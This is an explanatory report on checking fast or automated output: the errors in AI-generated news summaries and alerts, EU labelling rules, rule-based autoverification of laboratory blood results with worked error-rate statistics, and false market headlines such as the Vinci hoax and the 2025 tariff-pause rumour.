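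The journalists' union took POLITICO to arbitration. The union's contract required 60 days' notice of new AI tools that would materially affect its members' jobs, and human oversight of any AI used in newsgathering. On 26 November 2025 the arbitrator ruled that POLITICO had broken the contract with both tools. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) says the arbitrator found factual errors and a lack of context in the summaries, and "glaring errors" in the reports. The arbitrator wrote that AI would clearly be the better choice if speed were the goal and the publisher could give up accuracy and accountability, but that AI as POLITICO had used it "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output" when accuracy and accountability are the minimum standard.

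POLITICO's chief executive and its editor-in-chief told staff they respected the decision but that the company had to adapt quickly (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'*). In 2026 the company agreed to shut down the Report-Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries, the union announced in NewsGuild's *VICTORY*.

The ruling is good evidence that the tools made serious mistakes. This account of it comes from the union, which won, but management's statement to staff did not dispute the findings. The ruling is weak evidence of how often the tools made those mistakes, because the arbitrator had to decide whether POLITICO had kept to a contract, and the union's account gives no count of summaries or errors. The models of 2024 were also much weaker than today's. A newsroom that wanted to try again would have to measure its own tool's error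 rate.

Urgency is a poor excuse for the lack of review in either case. Anyone who needed to follow the debate by the second could watch it, so a summary would have lost little if an editor had held it for a few minutes. The policy reports weren't urgent, but they were hard to review because the tool wrote them for individual subscribers, and an editor would have had to be on call for each one.

People can disagree about whether some generated text is wrong. The Los Angeles Times later introduced an AI tool that added opposing views to opinion pieces. Within a day, according to KTVZ, it had presented the Ku Klux Klan of the 1920s as a product of "white Protestant culture" responding to social change, rather than as an explicitly hate-driven movement. The paper removed the comment. Gustavo Arellano, who wrote the column it appeared on, saw some truth in the comment, because people in Orange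 County had long played down the Klan that way. No database check would have flagged the passage, so it needed an editor who knew how readers would take it.

### Changes after the editor has finished

Apple's news summaries misreported stories that editors had already approved. In 2024 Apple added a feature to newer iPhones that used AI to condense a stack of notifications into a line or two. In December it turned a BBC headline about Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering an insurance executive, into a report that Mangione had shot himself. Mediaite's *Apple Suspends AI News Alerts After False BBC Story* reports that other summaries declared Luke Littler the winner of a darts final he had not yet played and said that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. These false alerts carried the BBC's logo. According to Willison (2024), Ken Schwencke, the author of Quakebot, spotted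 another false summary, which shortened a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, to "Netanyahu arrested".

The BBC complained in December. Apple did not respond until January 2025, when it promised an update to make AI's role in the summaries clearer. Critics thought this was not enough, and Apple then suspended the summaries for all news and entertainment apps, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface* reports that Apple kept the summaries for other apps, in italics and with a warning about mistakes.

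No editor could have reviewed these summaries. As Willison understood it, each phone wrote its own from the notifications its owner had received, so two people might see different summaries of the same headline. For the same reason, publishers could do little to check the summaries after release. The BBC could correct its own story, but it could not find out which readers had seen the false version. Apple could have tested the feature on thousands of old headlines before launch, especially those about deaths, arrests and results. It could also have let publishers opt out, so that their headlines appeared as written. Little would have been lost, because a headline is already a summary.

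### Crime alerts from police radio

Some apps use AI to turn police radio traffic into crime alerts. In July 2026, one alert reported that an officer had been shot in Waco, Texas. *Waco police warn residents about AI-generated crime alerts* (Leh, 2026) reports that the event was a training exercise and that the police asked residents to verify such alerts.

This error resembles the one in Hawaii, where an officer mistook a drill for a real missile attack. Better transcription might not have prevented it, since even a perfect transcript of a realistic drill describes a shooting. A reviewer reading the transcript would not help either, because the reviewer would be relying on the same feed as the machine. The useful check is to call the police, but people near a real gunman may not have time to wait for that.

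An app could instead send a provisional message, an early message that is marked as unconfirmed and makes only limited claims. "Unconfirmed radio traffic about a shooting near this address" would still have alarmed people in Waco, but they would not have read that somebody had shot an officer. The police could also reduce the problem by telling the companies that run these apps about drills in advance.

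### What EU law requires

The EU labelling rule described earlier, which exempts AI-generated text if a human has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility, is Article 50(4) of the AI Act. It covers text on matters of public interest, and Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* lists politics, public administration, the justice system and public health as examples. The "deployer", a person or organisation that uses the AI system professionally, must label the text. The exemption requires both conditions, so human review isn't enough if nobody accepts editorial responsibility.

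The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms. There has been some confusion about this because the EU amended the Act in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the changes. The amendment postponed the duty in Article 50(2), which requires companies that provide AI systems to put a machine-readable mark in their systems' output, but only for systems already on the market. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, notes that the Act's other transparency duties were not postponed. The postponement ended on 2 December 2026, according to DAC Beachcroft, so the marking duty now applies to those older systems too.

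The labelling rule lets a publisher skip human review to publish faster, as long as it labels the text. POLITICO's Live Summaries would have been legal under this rule if they had been labelled, despite their errors. A label lets readers be more careful, but it doesn't show them which sentence is wrong, and it doesn't help anyone defamed by a false sentence.

The rule is harder to apply to Apple's summaries. Under the European Commission's interpretation, the BBC's review would no longer count once an AI system had changed the meaning of the headline. But the BBC did not use the AI system, and the owner of the phone was not using it for work. Apple is the only other party the rule could cover. It built the feature, but might argue that its customers are the ones who use it.

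## How do laboratories decide which test results go out unchecked?

Laboratories use autoverification, in which software releases each result that passes a fixed set of rules and sends the rest to a person. *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results* (Ünlü Gül, Özcan and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to a 1967 paper on using computers to identify critical results.

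### The rules

Some rules concern the analyser, the machine that measures the blood. It regularly measures control samples with known values. If those results are wrong, the software stops automatic release, because patients' results may be wrong in the same way. At the Turkish hospital laboratory that Ünlü Gül and colleagues describe, release also stops if no control result has arrived within 24 hours, and staff get a text message when the average of recent patients' results drifts. The analyser also flags problems such as a clot or too little blood.

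Other rules check for substances in the sample that distort a test. The analyser shines light through the serum, the liquid part of the blood, to detect burst red cells, bile pigment and fat. Burst red cells raise the potassium result but don't affect many other tests, so the software holds only the affected results.

Laboratories set reporting limits for a test and hold results outside them for review. A laboratory can use the reference range, which covers about 95% of healthy people. It can also widen that range by the error it tolerates in the test, or use the range that contained the middle 96% of its past results. When Ünlü Gül and colleagues applied these limits to the same two million results, 77% were released with the reference range, 83% with the widened range and 85% with the range based on past results. They did not establish whether the extra results were correct. Results far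 outside the limits are critical values, which may mean that the patient's life is in danger, and these go to a person who contacts the clinician.

The delta check compares a result with the patient's previous one. Two results from a healthy person will differ a little, because the analyser is imprecise and because the body varies. Many laboratories therefore hold a result only if the change is larger than

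reference change value = Z × √2 × √(CVA² + CVI²)

CVA is the analyser's typical variation and CVI is the patient's natural variation, both in per cent. The formula includes √2 because both results vary, and Z sets how rarely chance alone should trigger the rule. *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used a CVA of 2%, a CVI of 1.2% and a Z of 2.58 for HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over two to three months. These values give a limit of 8.5%, which chance alone should exceed about once in a hundred comparisons.

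The laboratory must also decide how old a previous result can be and still be used for comparison. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, chose 60 days for thyroid tests at a Beijing hospital. Only 7.3% of patients had a repeat test within 14 days, compared with 62% within 60 days, so a 14-day limit would have left most patients without an earlier result to compare. New patients have no earlier result, so the laboratory has to rely on its other rules for them.

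Consistency rules compare different tests on the same patient. Some combinations are impossible, such as more direct bilirubin (one form of a bile pigment) than total bilirubin. Others suggest a particular mistake. For example, very low glucose with high potassium and few burst cells suggests that the sample sat too long before processing, because blood cells use up glucose and leak potassium over time.

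### One potassium result released, another held

*The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) lists the rules for auto-verifying potassium results at a university hospital in Çanakkale, Türkiye. The table applies these rules to two invented patients, using typical values for the reference range and the critical limit.

| Rule | Patient with 4.2 mmol/L | Patient with 7.4 mmol/L |
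|---|---|---|
| Controls and analyser flags | Normal | Normal |
| Burst red cells | None | None |
| Reference range, 3.5–5.1 | Inside | Outside |
| Critical limit, 6.5 | Below | Above |
| Change since last result, at most 14.4% | Down 4.5% from 4.4 | Up 72% from 4.3 |
| Calcium, at least 8 mg/dL if potassium is above 7 | 9.4 | 5.9 |
| Outcome | Released | Held |

The potassium of 7.4 looks like an emergency, but the low calcium suggests that the sample was contaminated with EDTA, a chemical that stops clotting in tubes for blood counts. EDTA is usually added as a potassium salt and also binds calcium, so a little of it in the wrong tube raises the potassium reading and lowers the calcium reading. A new sample would show whether the patient's potassium is really high.

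Smaller errors can get through. If slight contamination raised the other patient's potassium from 4.2 to 4.8, the result would still be in range and only 9% above the last one, and the calcium rule wouldn't apply. Swapped labels are even harder to catch. If a patient with a potassium of 6.8 receives somebody else's 4.2, the software may release it, and a human reviewer would see the same wrong label. The laboratory is most likely to discover the swap when the 6.8 turns up under the other person's name.

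The hospital originally used wider limits for potassium. During the trial period, when people still reviewed the results, they noticed that unstable voltage or changes in the water supply's conductivity could shift results slightly. The shifts were too small to trigger the delta check, and the software kept passing the affected results. The laboratory narrowed the limits to the reference range, which helps catch shifted results near the limits but not those in the middle of the range. Tracking the average of recent patients' results would be a better way to detect small shifts, and Çinpolat lists the lack of such a check as a shortcoming of the system.

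### How much the rules release

Between March and June 2022, the Beijing laboratory put 57,488 thyroid specimens through its rules, which released 43,224, or 75.2%. After staff adjusted some limits they had found too tight, the share rose to 77.8% and the median time in the laboratory fell from 122.1 to 88.6 minutes. Of the remaining holds, 70% were for values outside the limits, 26% for the delta check, 3.6% for analyser and control alerts, and 0.4% for consistency rules. Most holds therefore probably reflected illness or changing treatment rather than faulty measurements.

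The Çanakkale rules released 71.1% of test results but only 21% of whole tubes, because a tube passes only if every test on it passes. Çinpolat cites a 64% chance that a healthy person who has 20 tests will have at least one result outside the reference range. Each range covers 95% of healthy people, so the chance that all 20 results fall inside is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. At a pass rate of 71.1% per test, a tube with just five independent tests would have an 18% chance of passing.

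The gap between the pass rate for individual tests and the pass rate for whole samples is smaller when each sample has fewer tests. In *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays*, each of four blood-clotting tests passed about 93% of the time, and whole samples passed about 79% of the time. The gap also shrinks when the same samples tend to fail several tests. The five thyroid tests in Beijing had pass rates between 83.2% and 91.4%, so only 56% of five-test specimens would have passed if failures were independent. Far more passed, partly because thyroid disease tends to push several hormones out of range at once.

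The figure for tubes is a better guide to how much work a laboratory saves, because someone still has to open a report if even one of its results is held. In Çanakkale, the median time fell from 47 minutes to 41 for emergency tests and by 12 minutes for routine ones. The time saved depends partly on how long results used to wait for a reviewer. In Beijing, the rules saved about two hours per released HbA1c result.

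### What an error-free audit proves

A high release rate is useful only if the released results are correct. Çinpolat could not calculate how often wrong results were released, because the hospital had not compared human and automatic decisions on every sample. In its trial phase, the Beijing laboratory had two senior technologists review a random 151 of the 4,540 thyroid specimens that the rules had passed, and they found no errors.

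If the true error rate is q, the chance that all 151 specimens are correct is (1 − q)¹⁵¹, which equals 5% when q is 1.96%. The audit therefore rules out error rates above about 2% with 95% confidence. It can't rule out 1%, because a laboratory with that error rate would have a 22% chance of an audit with no errors. At an error rate of 1.96%, about 850 of the 43,224 specimens released in the following three months would have been wrong.

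The number of error-free samples needed to bring the bound down to q is

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − q)

The last column below assumes that the laboratory keeps auditing one in 30 of the specimens it releases and that volume stays the same as in those three months.

| Error rate to rule out | Error-free samples needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 10 days |
| 1% | 299 | 19 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6 months |
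| 0.01% | 29,956 | 5 years |

If the audit finds one error, the number of samples needed to show an error rate below 0.1% rises to about 4,700. The quickest remedy is to audit more samples at the start. If the technologists had reviewed all 4,540 passed specimens and found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would have been 0.07%.

All these figures assume that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only half, an audit of 151 specimens that finds no errors rules out only error rates above about 4%. Reviewers also disagree about what counts as an error. Ünlü Gül and colleagues gave 328 old reports to seven reviewers, who agreed with the rules on 79% to 88% of them. Of the 255 reports that the rules released, one reviewer would have held 6 and another 45. Ünlü Gül and colleagues take the agreement as a sign that the system is valid, but they couldn't retest the old samples, so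 nobody knows whether the rules or the reviewers were right when they disagreed.

Planted errors avoid this difficulty because the laboratory knows the right answer. The Beijing laboratory ran 503 simulated cases, and the software held all 307 that it should have held. But only three of those 307 imitated a faulty measurement. The rest imitated patients who had diseases or had undergone surgery, so the test is good evidence that the software recognises abnormal thyroids but weak evidence that it catches errors.

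### Testing the rules before switching them on

*Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a much larger system at Kingmed, a Chinese laboratory group. It applied 25,487 rules to 1.1 million results a day and automatically sent out about 80,000 reports a day. With that many rules, some will contain mistakes, and Kingmed tests them on real reports while staff are still issuing those reports themselves.

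Each new rule starts as "pending". When it applies to a report, a technician checks whether it worked as intended, and the laboratory deletes the rule if it didn't. Of 833 rules tested this way, 51 failed, mostly because of human errors such as a capital letter in the wrong place.

The laboratory then checks whether the rules for a whole test are complete. The software marks each report as passed or not, a person decides whether to issue it, and the software counts the passed reports that nobody changed. Automatic release begins when the count reaches a target, such as 3,000. If a reviewer changes a report that the software had passed and attributes the change to a fault in the rules, the count returns to zero and automatic release stops. Kingmed used this process to discover that its limits for urea were too wide and that its cortisol rules did not account for the time of day, although cortisol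 normally rises and falls over 24 hours.

A run of 3,000 reports without an error is almost exactly what is needed to support an upper bound of 0.1% on the error rate. However, reviewers saw the software's decision before reaching their own, which weakens the evidence. Jin and colleagues also report that the system had issued more than 3.5 million reports since 2019 without a complaint from a clinician. That is encouraging, but a wrong result that passes all the rules looks plausible, so a clinician may never discover the error.

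A recommended Chinese standard specifies validation over at least three months or 50,000 reports, and a recheck every year. The recheck is important because analysers, patients and software change.

### Why fixed rules suit blood tests

Most blood tests produce a number, which software can compare with a limit. The common errors are well known, and many leave a recognisable pattern, as EDTA contamination does. The software can also check a result against the patient's earlier one, which came from a different sample on a different day, whereas Quakebot relied on a single email. A laboratory also handles enough similar results to test its rules thoroughly before relying on them.

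Where these conditions are missing, laboratories keep a person in charge. For complex work such as pathology, Kingmed's software only warns the specialist, who still issues the report. Rules that work in one hospital may fail in another. The Beijing limits suit adults, who supplied 96.7% of the specimens. A children's hospital would need its own limits because children's hormone levels differ.

Unlike an earthquake alert, a doubtful potassium result is still useful if it arrives some minutes late. Laboratories can therefore use strict rules that hold many correct results for review, as long as someone is available to check the urgent ones.

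### A telephone call for critical results

The pathologist George Lundberg introduced the idea of a critical value in 1972, according to *Critical insights*. Software finds the dangerous results at once, and a person makes sure somebody acts on them. In Çanakkale, staff notify the clinician before verifying the result, so the check doesn't delay the warning.

US rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) require laboratories to alert whoever ordered the test "immediately" if a result suggests an imminent threat to life, but leave the details to the institution. The Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, requires each hospital in its *National Performance Goals* (2025) to define its critical results, who calls whom, and how soon the call must be made. Croatia's *National recommendations of the Working Group for Postanalytics* set a limit of 30 minutes between the release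 of the report and the call.

Laboratories' thresholds for urgent calls vary more from place to place than the biology does. In Ontario, according to *A New Perspective to Longstanding Challenges with Outpatient Hyperkalemia*, laboratories report a potassium between 6.2 and 6.6 mmol/L only from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., and call at any hour only if it is above 6.6. In Calgary, they call at any hour if it is above 6.2. A result of 6.4 at 9 p.m. would wait 11 hours in Ontario. Some of these results are false alarms caused by burst cells, which is a reason not to call everyone at night, but the delay puts patients whose results are real at risk.

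A call about a critical result works only if somebody answers. *Challenges with communication of critical laboratory results in a resource-limited setting* found that clinicians at a South African hospital acknowledged only two-thirds of critical results within 24 hours. Automatic text messages did no better than telephone calls, and some clinicians had not registered to receive them. A Boston laboratory cited in the same study took an average of 22 minutes to pass on a critical result. Staffing and contact lists probably explain more of the difference than how fast each laboratory detects the problem.

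The caller can provisionally report a suspicious result, such as the 7.4 above, by telling the doctor that the potassium is dangerously high, that the calcium suggests contamination, and that the laboratory needs a new sample now. The doctor can then examine the patient while waiting, without treating the number as certain.

### When the patient sees the result first

US patients often read their results online before their doctor does. The 21st Century Cures Act restricts "information blocking", meaning practices that interfere with access to electronic health information, and the rule that implements it took effect in April 2021. Many hospitals responded by releasing results to patients immediately. The laboratory's own checks still apply, but patients see the results without a doctor's explanation.

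The information-blocking rule does not require hospitals to upload results, as the law firm Pullman & Comley's *The New Information Blocking Rules* notes, but it makes general delays risky. ONC, the federal office responsible for the rule, states in its *FAQ Topics* (2021) that a blanket delay of several days for doctors to look for harmful results does not qualify for the exception for preventing harm. A doctor can withhold a particular patient's result if that would substantially reduce a risk to someone's life or physical safety, but distress alone is not enough. Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026) reports that ONC has put off decisions on changing the information-blocking rules.

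*Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results* surveyed 8,139 people at four academic medical centres and found that 96% preferred immediate access, even if no clinician had reviewed the result. *Patient Anxiety About Immediately Released Laboratory Test Results* (Suresh, Steitz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 13,898 patients at a Tennessee medical centre who had recently viewed results. Only 4.6% felt more anxious afterwards, and nearly 80% of those would still look immediately next time. Fewer than one in five people completed the questionnaire, so the true figures could differ.

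The averages don't show the cases that worry doctors most. Suresh and colleagues found that the odds of increased anxiety were about 55% higher for patients who had tests that could diagnose cancer. *Inpatient and Outpatient Radiology Report Access After the 21st Century Cures Act* lists patients learning of a cancer online among the policy's unintended effects, and cites a study in which 84% of 249 practitioners reported more calls from patients. Reynolds (2026), in the opinion piece *The diagnosis came before the doctor called*, cites a survey of more than 2,400 cancer patients, most of whom preferred to hear a diagnosis from their doctor. That needn't contradict the 96% figure, because people may want fast access to results in general but not want to learn from a screen that they have cancer.

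Whether patients understand their results is a separate problem. In a 2024 national survey, 58% of patients with recent tests had seen results before hearing from their clinician, and 66% of those felt they understood the results well (Richwine, Steitz and Everson, 2026, *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals*). But waiting for an expert doesn't always improve understanding. In *Patient experiences with hereditary cancer genetic test result release*, 92% of patients who got their results online reported them correctly, compared with 90% of those who heard from a genetic counsellor.

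Delaying results for everyone would therefore deny most patients the immediate access they want in order to protect a minority. When ordering a test, doctors could instead explain what an abnormal result might mean and ask whether the patient wants to see the result at once or talk first. In the 2024 survey, only 28% of patients said anyone had given them a choice about seeing results before their clinician could discuss them.

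## Who should check a headline that machines will trade on?

A market headline can lose its value much faster than a blood result, so news agencies that sell to traders publish within seconds. The person who approves a headline often has less time than it takes to read the document it is based on.

### From press release to trading program

A company with news, such as its quarterly profit or the departure of its chief executive, emails a press release to news agencies or posts it online. At the agency, a team called a speed desk picks out the important facts and publishes each as a one-line headline on terminals, the screens that banks and funds rent from companies such as Bloomberg. An official's statement takes the same route, but it may start as a television interview or social media post, so a journalist first has to work out what the official meant.

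Agencies also sell their news in a form that software can read. According to Fortune's *Tweet retreat* (2013), Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters, which owns Reuters, were already doing so. Their systems tagged individual words with a score for how positive or negative they were. A trading program added up the scores to judge whether the news was good or bad for a share, and could buy or sell before anyone had read the article.

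Reuters publishes around 100,000 business alerts a month. *From lab to newsroom* (Gupta, 2025) reproduces a conversation in which Reuters staff explained how they produce them. Software can handle structured data such as earnings figures. For other press releases, an AI tool called Fact Genie scans the document in under five seconds and suggests alerts, and a journalist decides whether to publish them. Reuters aims to send the key alerts within 30 seconds, and the first often goes out within six seconds. Customers pay for that speed. Talking Biz News quotes two researchers who wrote in July 2026 that a 30-second delay in reporting a central bank decision could cost traders significant sums.

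If the scan takes most of five seconds and the alert goes out after six, the journalist has had little more than a second to check it. According to ZenML, a software company that keeps a database of AI projects, the screen highlights the matching passage in the press release when a journalist clicks to approve an alert. This helps the journalist quickly see whether the tool has mistaken a loss for a profit. But the journalist can't tell from the highlighted passage whether the press release is genuine, because an alert based on a forged release would match its text too.

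Faster work with an AI tool can mean less checking. When Thomson Reuters gave its legal editors a tool that wrote summaries, junior editors worked faster, but senior editors took longer because they reread the original text.

### The Vinci hoax

On 22 November 2016, during trading hours, Bloomberg's speed desk in Paris received an email that looked like a press release from Vinci, a large French construction company. It falsely claimed that an internal audit had found accounting irregularities, that Vinci had made a loss in 2015 and the first half of 2016, and that it had dismissed its finance director. The times below come from the Cour de cassation's *Freedom of the press and the protection of financial markets* (2024), the judgment that settled the case.

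| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16:05 | The fake release arrives |
| 16:06:04 | Bloomberg publishes its first headline, and several more by 16:07 |
| Next few minutes | Vinci's share price falls 18.28% |
| 16:14:07 | Bloomberg starts deleting the headlines and publishing corrections, which continue until 16:52 |
| 17:02 | Vinci denies the story on its website |

Two journalists published these headlines, so the error got through a human review. They told investigators that they had looked at the date and place on the release and got the general impression that it came from a company they knew. They had not read it in full or seen the sender's email address. The first headline went out after 64 seconds, but the 590-word release takes about two and a half minutes to read at a typical adult speed.

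Plenty of clues suggested that the release was fake. Its tone was sensational, and it used legal phrases typical of English, although Vinci sent Bloomberg its releases only in French. It mentioned rumours of insolvency proceedings, but Vinci had reported healthy finances less than a month earlier. The domain name in the release wasn't Vinci's, and the release wasn't on Vinci's website.

Bloomberg's procedures for catching hoaxes included a list of past fakes and software that warned journalists when a release came from an unknown or unreliable address. But its journalists began checking only after Vinci's former official correspondent told them that the domain was wrong and that someone had faked a Vinci release two years before.

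Investors who sold after the headlines lost €6.5 million. People who bought from them at the low price presumably gained much of that when the shares partly recovered, so the market as a whole lost less than the sellers did. The sellers still had reason to trust such headlines less.

### The fine and the court's answer

France's financial regulator, the AMF, fined Bloomberg €5 million in December 2019 under EU market abuse law. The law forbids spreading false information that is likely to distort a share price if the publisher knew, or should have known, that it was false. In September 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the decision but cut the fine to €3 million, because the AMF had given Bloomberg no credit for correcting the story quickly. Bloomberg said afterwards that its journalists were "the victims of a sophisticated hoax", according to Bloomberg News' *Bloomberg Fined $3.5 Million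 in French Appeal Over Hoax Release* (2021). It then appealed to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, with the support of five press-freedom and journalists' groups.

The dispute was mainly about Article 21 of the EU regulation. When someone publishes false information for journalistic purposes, the article requires authorities to consider press freedom and the profession's own rules, unless the publisher profited from the information or meant to mislead the market. Bloomberg argued that authorities could punish a journalist only in those two cases, so anyone acting in good faith was safe. It also argued that the law was too vague, since France has no official code for journalists, and that the penalty was excessive for people who had been deceived and had published the first denial.

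The press groups worried about the effect on other newsrooms. In *Bloomberg v. Autorité des Marchés Financiers*, a summary of the groups' case at the earlier appeal, the US-based Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press argues that the regulator was imposing its own editorial standards and that a €5 million fine would deter financial reporting.

On 14 February 2024 the Court of Cassation rejected Bloomberg's appeal. It held that Article 21 protects journalists who follow their profession's rules, even if what they publish is false, but not those who break those rules, even in good faith. It found the rules clear enough, because journalists' organisations had written charters that put verification ahead of urgency, and Bloomberg's own guide made checking that a press release was authentic the first step. It also found the fine proportionate. The legal maximum was €100 million, and Bloomberg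 had neither disclosed its turnover nor argued that the fine threatened its survival.

The court's approach seems right because it fines agencies only when they skip reasonable checks. If they were fined for every false headline, they would hold back a lot of true news. Reducing the fine for a quick correction also gives an agency a reason to withdraw a doubtful story at once instead of defending it.

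The press groups have a stronger case against the court's view that press freedom can be narrower for financial news aimed at investors. The court reasoned that such news matters less in a democracy than subjects of general interest. But accounting fraud at a large company also affects its workers, suppliers and customers, and the first report of a real fraud may look much like the Vinci release. The ruling also leaves open how much checking is enough for an alert that customers expect in six seconds.

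### A tariff pause that nobody had announced

Bloomberg had a document to check, but nobody has yet identified the source of the headline that sent the US stock market soaring on 7 April 2025. Share prices had been falling since President Trump announced broad tariffs on 2 April, and investors were desperate for good news. At about 8:30 a.m. a Fox News presenter asked Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, whether the administration would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett answered only that the president would decide. The table draws on Czopek (2025), *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause*, and CNN's *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025).

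| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:09 a.m. | Share prices start to climb |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an X account with about 1,000 followers, posts that Hassett said Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China |
| 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, an X account with about 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg, repeats it |
| 10:14 | ForexLive, a market news site, warns that the source is unclear |
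| 10:15 | A CNBC presenter reads the headline on air |
| 10:19 | Reuters sends an alert, citing CNBC |
| 10:33 | CNBC reports that the White House calls the story "fake news" |
| 12:28 p.m. | Reuters formally withdraws its alert |

The market swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, according to NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025). Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) describes a swing of 8% in about half an hour. Hammer Capital denied inventing the headline and said trading desks had been passing it around since 10:09, which fits when prices began to rise.

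Each person who repeated the headline had a reason to think it was true. The owner of the Walter Bloomberg account told the Wall Street Journal that the market's movement had made it seem credible. But the headline was probably moving the market, so the rally was not evidence that it was true. CNBC's presenters found the headline while trying to explain the rally, and one of them said on air that they would try to find out where it came from. According to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*, a CNBC employee then wrongly believed that a colleague had confirmed the headline and put it in the on-screen banner without the presenter's doubt.

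By 10:20 the claim had appeared on two X accounts, a television channel and a news agency, all apparently repeating the same unknown source. A trading program that waited for a second outlet to report it would still have bought shares on false news.

The claim was also plausible, and an editor who knew the subject well might have been more likely to believe it. Two days later, Trump announced a 90-day delay of some tariffs for all countries except China, almost exactly as the false headline had described.

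A better check was to search a transcript of Hassett's Fox News interview. The interview had been public for more than an hour and a half, and the search would have taken seconds. It would have shown that Hassett hadn't said what the headline claimed in that interview, which was a good reason to wait, although he could have said it somewhere else. Only the White House could settle the question, and it issued its denial 18 minutes after CNBC first read out the headline.

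CNBC and Reuters could have sent a provisional message in the meantime, such as "Shares jump on unconfirmed report of tariff pause". It would have been accurate and explained the rally to people watching. But a trading program that only adds up the scores of words might treat this headline as good news too, so the news outlets would also need to put "unconfirmed" in a separate data field that programs could act on.

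### When the account is genuine

On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a US news agency, and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Share prices fell, briefly cutting the value of the companies in the S&P 500 index by $121 billion, according to WatersTechnology's *Post ‘Hash Crash,’ Social Media Traders Experience Trust Issues*. Prices recovered after the AP denied the story. Checking that the post came from the AP's real account would have missed the error, but searching the AP's news service would probably have caught it.

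On 10 March 2026, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, posted that the navy had escorted an oil tanker through the Strait of Hormuz. The post was false, though no hacker was involved. The war with Iran had almost closed the strait, so a successful escort would have meant more oil for the world market. Roytburg (2026), in *The fog of war is coming from inside the White House*, reports that US crude fell by as much as 19%. Oil was already getting cheaper that day, according to Bloomberg's *US Didn’t Escort Tanker Through Hormuz, Refuting Wright Post* (2026), so the post doesn't explain all of that fall. Wright's department soon deleted the post, and the White House confirmed that there had been no escort.

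The post came from the right account, but it contradicted what the country's top general had told reporters hours earlier. He had said the military was only starting to assess whether escorts were feasible, according to Argus Media's *Hormuz escort claim pushes oil futures lower* (2026). Anyone who compared the two statements had a reason to wait. Bloomberg's *Wright Says He Takes ‘Full Ownership’ for Erroneous Tanker Post* (2026) reports that Wright blamed a miscommunication and promised to review the department's posts personally. His review will help only if someone also checks claims about escorts with the navy.

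Traders may have become more careful. Davis and Geman (2026) report in *Why oil markets are ignoring Trump's "truths"* that by August, oil prices were moving less and less after President Trump's posts about the war. That makes false posts less harmful, but it also makes true posts less informative to the market.

### AI-written market news in 2026

There seems to be no confirmed case from 2026 of an AI-generated false headline moving a major market. The nearest was a February essay by Citrini Research, which imagined how AI might destroy office jobs and cause a financial crisis by 2028. IBM's shares fell 13% the next trading day and several software companies lost more than 9%, according to *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026). *AI-Assisted Essays are Shaking Markets* (Copyleaks, 2026) estimates that AI wrote a small part of the essay, but Copyleaks sells AI-detection software, and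 such estimates are often wrong. The essay was also openly hypothetical, so a fact-checker would have had nothing to correct.

AI has helped people try to deceive investors. In November 2026, a London court sentenced a man for inventing a £154 million takeover bid for an oil company whose shares he owned. Tech Times UK's *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover* (2026) reports that he had used ChatGPT for document templates and guidance. He pressed the company to announce the bid, but its chief executive thought a cash offer at almost twice the share price was too good to be true.

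In August a Chinese regulator penalised an investor who had used AI in 2023 to turn rumours into 17 false articles about a producer of soda ash, a chemical used to make glass. He traded soda ash futures while the articles circulated and made a profit of 85,000 yuan, according to 金融界's *警惕AI金融“小作文”！“95后”投资者造谣套利遭重罚* (2026). He said that he had only combined online rumours and that AI had written the text, but the regulator rejected that defence.

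Language models will make fake press releases harder to recognise by their style. The Vinci release contained odd English phrases, but a forger today could have a model write it in fluent corporate French. It is therefore becoming more important for journalists to check where a release came from than to judge how it reads.

### Earnings stories that can wait

Most automated financial news is routine. In 2014 the AP began using software to write about companies' quarterly earnings. Coverage rose from around 400 companies a quarter to more than 4,000, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). The software combines figures from the company's press release, analysts' reports and the share price. According to *Robo-journalism and Capital Markets*, by Blankespoor, deHaan and Zhu, the stories appear a few hours after the earnings announcement. By then the fastest traders have finished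 trading on the news.

The AP introduced the stories for different companies at different times, so Blankespoor and colleagues could separate the stories' effect from other market changes. They found that the stories increased trading and made the shares easier to buy and sell, probably because small investors noticed companies the press had ignored. The extra trading lasted three to four days, according to deHaan, quoted in Talking Biz News. The stories made no measurable difference to how quickly prices absorbed the earnings news. This is good evidence that automated stories can be useful even when they are slow and contain nothing new, but it doesn't show how much harm incorrect stories do.

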